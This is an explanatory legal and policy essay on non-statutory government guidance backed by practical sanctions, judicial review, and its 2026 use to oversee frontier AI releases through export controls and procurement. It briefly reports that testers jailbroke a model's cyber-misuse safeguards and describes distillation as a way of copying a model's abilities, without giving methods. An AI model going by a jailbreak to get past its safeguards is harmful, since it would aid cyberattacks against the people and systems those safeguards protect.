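# Non-statutory government guidance backed by practical sanctions, its judicial review, and its use to oversee frontier AI

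## What non-statutory guidance is and how it can bind in practice

Non-statutory guidance is a statement of what the government wants done that is not law and is not issued under a statutory power. Examples include official travel warnings, design manuals for pavements and circulars to doctors. Ignoring such guidance is not in itself an offence, but people and companies often comply because they can otherwise lose a contract, a licence, an insurance payout or their good reputation. Such a loss is a practical sanction, as distinct from a legal penalty, which punishes the breach of a binding rule.

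Much of the law on non-statutory guidance developed around subjects such as immigration, medicines and pollution. It is new to frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In June 2026 President Trump directed American agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining some of these companies' models before release. His Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any authority for a mandatory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned the same month, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that companies could come to feel they have to follow the framework.

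### The ladder from statute to advice

Statutes rank highest. A legislature passes them, and everyone they cover must obey them. Britain's Gambling Act 2005, which governs betting shops and casinos, is a statute. Delegated legislation ranks next. A minister or agency writes it under a power in a statute, and it also binds as law. The Food (Promotion and Placement) (England) Regulations 2021, which limit where shops can display unhealthy food, are delegated legislation. Americans usually call such rules regulations. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of agency guidance, says that under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 an agency must usually publish notice of a proposed rule, let the public comment, explain its decision and publish the final rule, all within the subject on which Congress gave it power.

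Guidance that an official issues under a statute ranks lower. The Gambling Act requires the Gambling Commission to issue guidance to local authorities on how to carry out their functions under the Act. The authorities must "have regard" to it, so they must consider it but may decide not to follow it. Guidance with no statutory basis, such as the British Foreign Office's travel advice, ranks lowest. A family that flies to a country against that advice breaks no law. However, *Judicial Review and Guidance*, by the public lawyers Hickman and Poole, points out that the family will probably have no valid travel insurance. Many people learned this during the COVID-19 pandemic.

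In 2021 a House of Lords committee sorted guidance into the kind people must comply with, the kind they must have regard to and the kind that merely assists. It wanted the first two kinds to go before Parliament, as legislation does. Some guidance has the force of law. For example, under the Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018, ministerial guidance determines whether force against a person counts as "negligible".

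Guidance can be nearly compulsory for a public body even when no statute backs it. In *Ali v Newham* (2012), according to Local Government Lawyer, the High Court held that a London council had to follow national guidance on tactile paving, the textured slabs that help visually impaired people find a crossing. But guidance cannot change a statute. In a case about which buildings count as higher-risk under the Building Safety Act 2022, a tribunal refused to rely on the government's guidance on counting storeys, calling it "not a reliable method of interpretation of law", according to another Local Government Lawyer article.

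A document's title doesn't show what kind of guidance it is, because officials use "policy", "code", "circular", "advice" and "handbook" more or less interchangeably. Hickman and Poole instead sort guidance by whose conduct it concerns. During the pandemic, for example, each police force had its own guidance on how its officers would use their powers under the lockdown regulations, which Hickman and Poole call self-directing guidance. National policing bodies issued coordinating guidance to bring the separate forces into line. Ministers published public guidance that mixed health advice with their own view of what the regulations meant, and many readers probably struggled to tell the two apart.

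### Why governments choose guidance

The most obvious reason to use guidance is speed. Officials can often issue it without consulting anyone or putting it before a legislature, and they can amend or withdraw it just as easily. In July 2026, mandatory evaluation of AI models before release was still only proposed in legislation before Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while the executive order had given agencies sixty days to design the voluntary version.

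Flexibility matters most where officials do not yet understand the technology. Provisional guidance commits them to less than a regulation would, and they can grant exceptions as they learn. Courts have also tended to review guidance lightly, which Hickman and Poole list among its attractions.

Publishing a request also requires no vote, so a government without a dependable majority can still do it. The Lords committees complained in 2021 of "disguised legislation" that escapes parliamentary scrutiny, and American critics make the same complaint about federal agencies. In American usage, as Parrillo (2018) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, "guidance" covers every general statement, short of a binding regulation, about how an agency plans to use its discretion or read the law. *Backdoor rulemaking*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, uses figures from the Pacific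 Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, to put the total at more than 73,000 documents by September 2020 and well over 100,000 within two years under the Biden administration. Some of that growth may reflect better record-keeping, since systematic tracking had only just begun.

### Effect, a hearing and the merits

Three questions about the guidance need separate answers: whether it has real effect, whether a court will hear a challenge to it, and whether the challenge will succeed.

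Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* provides good evidence of how guidance works in practice. Between September 2016 and July 2017, he interviewed 135 people across eight fields of American regulation, about half of them in industry and a quarter in federal agencies. He found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance that is officially optional. A company that needs an agency's approval before it can act, and that would suffer from a refusal or delay, has a strong reason to do what the agency seems to want. Companies under constant monitoring follow guidance to build up goodwill, because the rules are complicated and they will eventually break one. The careers of a company's own compliance officers arguably depend on good relations with the agency. A company that fears enforcement has to weigh the chance of detection, the cost of the proceedings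 even if it wins, the risk of losing and the size of the penalty.

Guidance has less force where those conditions are weak. Parrillo's interviewees thought companies were less likely to follow it in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection work, for instance, and in workplace safety at smaller firms.

Robert Anthony, whose 1992 article still dominates the American debate, thought agencies often meant to coerce. Parrillo thinks intent is mostly irrelevant, because the pressure comes from the way Congress built the regulatory scheme and would exist whatever officials intended. On his account, agencies that refuse exceptions usually do so because they worry that a favoured company's competitors will protest or ask for the same treatment, or because they lack the staff to assess each request. He allows that officials sometimes refuse to reconsider simply because they think their guidance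 is right, and he regards that as the least excusable reason.

His account is persuasive for the agencies he studied. He found his interviewees by referral from one to the next, so the study identifies the sources of pressure but doesn't measure how common each is. A larger limit on applying his account to AI is that these agencies already had statutory schemes to administer, and by his own argument those schemes produced most of the pressure to follow guidance. In an industry without such a scheme, the pressure has to come from another source.

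Courts can hear challenges to guidance through judicial review, in which they examine whether a public body acted within its powers and by a lawful process, not whether its policy was wise. When a document is only advice, government lawyers can object that it has changed nobody's legal position. This objection does not always succeed. In *Gillick* (1985), a British case about contraception for under-16s, Lord Bridge described an official memorandum as purely advisory but still held that a court could correct an error of law in it. The question of whether heavy practical effect should be enough to get a hearing also arises in Japan and South Korea, where official requests for voluntary compliance form a legal category called administrative guidance.

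Parrillo thinks that only a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of guidance is ever litigated. A company that must go back to the same agency for its next licence has a strong reason not to sue. The absence of a judgment against a piece of guidance is therefore poor evidence that it was lawful or harmless.

A challenger who does get a hearing still has to show a legal fault. One such fault is acting beyond one's powers (*ultra vires*), which means doing something that no statute or other source of legal authority permits. Procedural faults also count, such as when a US agency uses "guidance" to impose what is really a binding rule without public notice and comment. Many challengers lose at this stage. The UK Supreme Court, for example, upheld non-statutory Home Office guidance to the police on disclosing information about child sex offenders. Burton (2025), in *When Is Guidance Unlawful on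 the Ground of Illegality?*, has little doubt that the scope for challenges of that type has narrowed since, but is less sure how far.

### The basis of the request and the basis of the sanction

A request may have no statutory basis even when the licence or contract power that gives it force has a valid one.

Daintith (1982), in *Legal Analysis of Economic Policy*, explains how this gap arises. In his model, a government changes people's behaviour by making some choices more or less attractive relative to others, using force, wealth or respect. Suppose it wants people to stop buying foreign television sets. It can use force by banning or taxing them, wealth by subsidising domestic makers, or respect by running a campaign urging people to buy British. The campaign needs hardly any law.

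The British government has needed legislation to coerce people since the constitutional struggles of the seventeenth century. As early as 1611, the courts told James I that he could not forbid new building in London, or the making of starch from wheat, by proclamation. Parliament also insisted on approving government spending, but it did so to protect taxpayers from waste and gave little thought to protecting suppliers from the government. The annual spending legislation therefore fixes sums and purposes but leaves ministers wide discretion over the terms on which they deal with anyone. Withholding a contract can hurt a company about as much as a fine, and a minister may need no new statute to do it.

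From 1975 the British government, which had a weak position in Parliament, enforced a policy of holding down wages by withholding grants and contracts and by writing restrictive terms into them. In the last and most controversial phase, its target was only that settlements should average 10 per cent over the year, so officials had to judge employers case by case, as they would under a licensing scheme, but without a licensing statute. Critics called this unconstitutional but had trouble saying why. Daintith advised them to specify whether they objected to the aim, the use of contracts as a punishment, or the combination. That is good advice for AI policy too, though he developed his model only for the United Kingdom, and public purchasing rules vary by country.

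Governments have four main ways to give guidance force. An agency that controls a licence can refuse or delay it until the applicant does what the guidance asks. A government buyer can write the guidance into its purchasing terms, which makes it binding on the supplier because, as an article in Local Government Lawyer notes, a contract binds by the consent of those who sign it. A government can refuse to do any business with a company, and sometimes exclude it from the work that contractors do for the government. If a company publicly promises to follow the guidance and then breaks that promise, a regulator may be able to treat this as deception under general law.

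The choice of lever matters because anyone who goes to court has to decide whether to attack the guidance or the sanction behind it. Suppose a ministry asks chemical companies to run a safety test that no statute requires, and lets it be known that those who decline will wait longer for their export permits. If a company challenges the request, the ministry will reply that it was only advice. If the company challenges the delay, the ministry will point to its statutory discretion over permits. Each reply may be correct on its own. The company has a better argument if it challenges the two together, because the legislature gave the ministry control of exports for certain purposes, and obtaining safety tests was not one of them. A ruling against the request alone would leave the ministry able to use its permit power to back the next request. Most companies would settle for a ruling against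 the delay, since the request would then have no sanction behind it.

Once the ministry announces that it will weigh the test when it decides on permits, it has issued self-directing guidance about its own powers. Hickman and Poole explain that British courts will expect the ministry to follow this policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it, and to stay open to exceptions even if the policy's wording is mandatory. Applicants gain some predictability and a document they can challenge.

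Government action is hardest to challenge when it rests on a contract. In *Government by Contract*, Wilken (2023), a British barrister, considers schemes that the government runs by contract and that are not directly based on any statute or regulation. He sees little prospect of arguing that such a scheme exceeds its enabling statute, because it has none. He adds that once a company has signed, what the government does under the contract is not open to judicial review. Other lawyers may put the point less absolutely, but on his view a company that objects to the terms should do so before it signs.

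## Licence powers behind the voluntary American review of frontier models

The agencies that Parrillo studied could put pressure on companies because Congress had already given them a regulatory scheme to run. But no federal statute requires an AI developer to get permission before it releases a model, and President Trump signed an order that made government review of frontier models voluntary. The Commerce Department can require a licence for exports, however, and it used that power against Anthropic, a frontier developer, ten days after the order, in June 2026. Anthropic then withdrew its two newest models worldwide.

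### What Executive Order 14409 asks developers to do

Section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register, covers only the risks from frontier models' cyber capabilities. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until 1 August to work out which models the government should examine and to design the voluntary framework.

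To identify the models, the agencies develop classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models to designate as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order doesn't define the term more fully, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer therefore can't tell from any public document whether its next model will be covered.

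Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. The developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

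In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although S&P Global (2026) and other outlets have described them as a period before public release. The partners then have the model to themselves for a period that the order does not limit. A developer that takes part in every stage could therefore wait well over a month before selling the model to everyone.

The wait would have been longer under a draft that Trump walked away from in May, which gave the government 90 days, as Tom's Hardware reported. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. BGR also noted that, in this part of the order, the signed version added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The order involves him through the National Institute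 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and testing, but his department also controls exports.

Section 3 of Trump's order ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. An agency could still demand a licence under other law, because the order preserves whatever legal authority agencies already had. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had treated the voluntary review as compulsory. When the Commerce Department demanded a licence from Anthropic ten days later, it relied on export law, so the demand did not contradict the order's text.

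The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own safety tests found. It also warns that a federal store of this information could attract attackers. The weakness of a voluntary scheme for the government is that a major developer can decline to join.

### Testing before the order

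Some developers had let the government test their models before Trump signed anything. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. They covered access to models, not decisions about when a company may release them.

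Anthropic took part willingly, by its own account. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes nearly two years of collaboration with the government on testing before deployment, and ten weeks of work with officials on the approach that became the executive order. Before Anthropic launched the Fable model in June, government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff tried to break through the model's safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

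The order added a secret threshold, a waiting period and a role for officials in choosing the first customers, none of which testing alone had required.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

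At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, Anthropic needed an individual licence until further notice to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

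Anthropic switched off both models for all users that night, although the letter did not stop it from serving Americans. The company explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a software engineer in Ohio on a temporary work visa is also a foreign person under the export rules, as were some of Anthropic's own employees. Since a mistake could bring criminal penalties, the only safe course was to cut off everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

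Officials may not have intended a complete shutdown. Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed fast-moving technology and personality differences for the hasty use of a blunt instrument. The timing was bad for the company, which had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before, at a valuation above $900 billion according to Bloomberg.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the letter, after learning that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported this concern, though it was unclear which organisation was involved or how the White House found out.

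On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary to say that users could jailbreak Anthropic's models, that is, get around their safeguards. That weekend, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the export control after he refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks thought the fault serious enough to compare the result to a working cyber weapon. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

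Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's deployment. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the problem, and that in the earlier case involving a global telecom company, it had cut off access to Mythos without needing a threat. On the day of the letter, Anthropic complained that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It considered the findings minor and said other companies' public models could match them. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if the government applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

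Both sides accept that someone found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how dangerous that was, and outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because Anthropic tested its own product and the government published no analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on a risk evaluation and not on a phone call. When a member pressed him on who had done the analysis, he cited CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If accurate, that is awkward for the government, although strong safeguards can still have one serious hole.

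Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. But Trump addressed the order to agencies, which had until August to design the framework, so in June there was no framework for Anthropic to break. Some officials seem to have expected companies to behave as if the review already existed.

Even if officials told Anthropic that it could release Fable, as alleged, their approval had no legal effect because no law required it. The Commerce Department was therefore free to disregard it three days after the launch. A real licence would normally have given the company more protection.

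Many observers suspected that the administration had singled Anthropic out, since it was already in a bitter dispute with the company over military use of Anthropic's models. A White House official told Axios that the matters were completely unrelated. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. That supports the suspicion but does not prove it, because no other company had drawn the same warning from Amazon.

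### How an "is informed" letter works

Exporters normally check a published list of controlled items to find out whether they need a licence. But BIS can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Kessler told the committee that the process also does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The departments did no such review in Anthropic's case.

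According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern specific buyers, and public rules often follow. The letter to Anthropic was unusually broad because it covered every foreign national.

Unlike guidance, such a letter is a legal command backed by penalties, provided that BIS has the power to send it. It matters for the voluntary review because a developer that declines now knows it could receive one.

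Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Act. It lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

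Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. Reuters reported that Lutnick had noted a risk of use by military intelligence in countries of concern, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts could be accurate if he named a kind of risk but left out the facts behind it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay on the letter in the Harvard Law Review, supports that reading. It criticizes Lutnick for never explaining which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

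### Whether remote use of a model is an export

A Fable user sends a request to a computer that Anthropic controls and receives an answer, while the model stays on that computer. Whether the Commerce Department could regulate this depends on two terms in the export rules. An "export" includes sending a controlled item out of the United States. A "deemed export" is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

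Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy. They fit export law best because they are the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that these employees could include the researchers the company needed to repair the fault.

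Model outputs are a more inventive basis for the licence power. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. If a model wrote instructions for such a tool, its answer might count as technology, and the company would plainly have released it to whoever asked. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter names the models but mentions neither outputs nor the controlled items they might help to build. It also objects that answers nobody has yet requested are at most a potential release, which BIS has said is not enough.

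Even if the theory works for some answers, it does not easily justify a ban on all use, because most people ask Fable for nothing dangerous. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal argument then depends on whether the filters are reliable, which the two sides dispute.

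The broadest claim is that any foreign use of the model is an export or a release. The main obstacle to this claim is BIS's past statements. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown on Mondaq, reports that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because such access reveals nothing.

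The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could obtain much of a model's ability through distillation, without ever seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic can hardly dismiss the danger, having often accused foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, recover the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should likewise not count as a release.

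The comparison is useful but not decisive, because it depends on distillation being about as laborious as reconstructing source code, and a well-funded laboratory might find it easier. Even then, distillation requires a very large number of questions. The risk of distillation could therefore justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it is a poor reason to block ordinary use, such as a Canadian accountant asking Fable about a spreadsheet.

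In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology if it became law. The Mayer Brown lawyers take the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. The bill is some evidence of this, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubts about powers that an agency may already have.

The letter's geographic scope is a further problem, because it applied worldwide while the military intelligence rule covers only a defined set of countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that public reports of the models' offensive abilities give the government's fear some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for turning that fear into a worldwide licence requirement. The department could argue, correctly, that a hostile intelligence service can easily pose as a customer in a friendly country. But the same argument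 would apply to almost any product sold online, and it would leave the list of countries with little purpose.

Anthropic might also have used an exception for software already in wide circulation, an option the Harvard essay calls plausible. Sanctions law would not have given the government an easy alternative. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia, but the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials" and has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

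Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard essay and Mayer Brown's lawyers expressed more doubt once the letter's terms were available. Their doubts seem well founded for ordinary users. The government's position is strongest for foreign employees with direct access to the weights, who were a tiny share of the people the letter affected. A published rule would also be easier to defend legally than a private letter that assumed a new meaning of "export". Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could announce the technical features that worry it and place models with those features in a temporary control category, so that every developer would know which models were covered.

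Members of Congress asked about the new use of export law within a week. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June that the action raised important questions for the whole American AI industry. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and a week later the controls were no longer in force.

### The terms on which the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement for Mythos only for organisations named in an annex. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The controls on Fable stayed in place. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according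 to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick lifted the rest on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that he said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. His letter, which Reuters saw and DW described, tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, among other promises.

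Anthropic made one technical change, training a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more of its customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic's promises about future models covered much more than the fault. It will give the government early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, and will assign staff to work alongside the testers. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

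These promises cover much of what the executive order had set out for voluntary cooperation. The dispute officially began over the risk of foreign military intelligence, and it ended with Anthropic agreeing to work with the government on its future releases. Anthropic says the list includes both existing work and new proposals, which its earlier record makes believable. But it does not say which promises were new, so outsiders cannot tell how much the shutdown added.

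### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and that officials had asked it to start with trusted partners. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were about 20 of these partners.

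It is unclear how OpenAI chose the partners. The company said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them "government-approved". The difference matters because the government decides who may buy a model if the company waits for officials to approve its customers, but not if the company only tells officials who they are.

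OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and the people who defend computer systems. It reluctantly went along because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* reports that CAISI tested the model and that OpenAI sent technical specialists to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios cited one person familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*. Stan reported the clearance the next day. OpenAI planned to release the model on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

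None of these reports mentions a licence requirement for GPT-5.6 or an "is informed" letter to OpenAI. If the reports are right, OpenAI held back the model at the government's request and released it once officials agreed, although no law required it to wait. This is usually called de facto licensing. One release is too few to establish a system, and Mint described the decisions as case by case.

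### Pressure and the companies' own reasons

The agencies reportedly settled the voluntary framework in August 2026, but the government has not published it. The public does not know how long the trusted partners may have exclusive access to a model, whether officials can reject a partner, or what happens to a developer that withdraws partway through. The benchmarks are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

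At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export licences, gave a partial answer. According to S&P Global, he said that any company thinking of bypassing the order's process is now aware that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of its models. His reply publicly connected export licences to a review that the president had called voluntary.

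This answer is the best evidence that the review has a practical sanction behind it, but it is only one answer at a hearing, and Kessler announced no policy of punishing companies that decline. He also said he expected more rules on frontier releases, though he doubted that more regulation means more national security. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to all. Private letters are also harder to plan for, because a developer cannot study the terms its competitors received.

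It is harder to show that the threat changed what companies did. The testing is weak evidence of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to it well before June 2026. They had good reasons of their own to agree, since government testers may find faults that a company has missed, and a tested model is probably easier to sell to a bank or a power company. Amodei had also argued in an essay that same month, before the letter arrived, that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

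The delay to GPT-5.6 is better evidence, because OpenAI did not want it. By then every developer had seen the government take a rival's best models off the market overnight. Yet OpenAI never said that it feared a similar letter, and its explanation is equally consistent with wanting officials' goodwill while they were still writing the framework. It may have had both motives. Records of what officials told OpenAI before 26 June would help to distinguish them. It would also help if a developer released a covered frontier model without the review, because the Commerce Department would then have to decide whether to use the tools that Kessler described.

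## Government purchasing terms as a way to enforce guidance

The tools Kessler mentioned to Congress were export controls, but the government can also pressure AI developers as their customer. Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that purchasing terms could make the voluntary review a condition of doing business with the federal government, without any new law.

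### How a preference becomes a requirement

Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, describes three routes. The most visible is a statute, such as Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. The law doesn't regulate private sales, but vendors had to document that their products conformed, and other large buyers began asking for the same document. Vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than separate federal and commercial versions.

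A president can instead order agencies to change how they buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, turns the order into instructions, and agencies turn those into contract clauses. Amending the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for federal purchases, takes time, but agencies can depart from it for whole classes of contracts in the meantime. Within days of Executive Order 14409, for example, the president issued a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly went against the memorandum's AI policies. This included contracts on which those companies were only subcontractors.

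The informal route needs neither Congress nor the president. An official buying an AI system can ask about the frontier review in a single solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. The official can also consider participation in the review when judging whether a bidder is "responsible", meaning fit to perform the contract. A prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the agency, can then demand participation from its own suppliers.

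In a solicitation, the preference can be a floor or an evaluation advantage. A company that does not meet a floor cannot win. An evaluation advantage only improves a bidder's score. Suppose two companies offer the Treasury a coding assistant at the same price, and the solicitation gives ten points out of a hundred for government security testing. The company without the testing can still bid, but it starts ten points behind. Tillipman thinks such an advantage is often more powerful than a floor at first, because companies adapt to it before anyone has announced a mandate. An agency can turn the advantage into a floor later.

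Agencies have their own reason to rely on a central review, since few can test a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the platform through which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. Officials can also defend their choice of model more easily if something goes wrong when the government has examined it. But a "covered" designation means only that a model is capable enough to need special handling, and is not a mark of quality.

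A losing bidder can protest. American law lets an agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require, so the Treasury would have to explain why it needed the testing. Tillipman warns that the bidder may be able to challenge the published terms of a solicitation but not the classified benchmark behind them.

Her account of the frontier review is a forecast. Agencies have already gone much further with another AI policy, on political bias.

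### The rules on "unbiased AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers to favour an ideology. Companies can still sell other customers models that meet neither principle.

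That December, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued a memorandum telling agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as M-26-04, required terms on the two principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM. Where practicable, agencies should also amend existing contracts before using an option to extend them. The order also called for guidance on other kinds of AI, according to the law firm McCarter & English (2026). Vought let agencies decide when to apply the rules to them. He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to follow the rules there too. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

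Most of M-26-04 concerns disclosure by vendors. A vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. For some uses an agency can ask for more, including the hidden instructions that steer the model, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. Vought told agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* treats the memorandum as mainly a disclosure rule. A footnote lets agencies use the disclosures to compare offers if the solicitation says so, which means the required documents can also give a vendor an advantage in the evaluation.

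Neutrality is much harder to enforce than disclosure, because an agency can easily see whether a vendor has handed over its test results but would struggle to prove that an answer about abortion or gun control was biased. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* cites a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that calls true political neutrality in AI impossible in theory and in practice. Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

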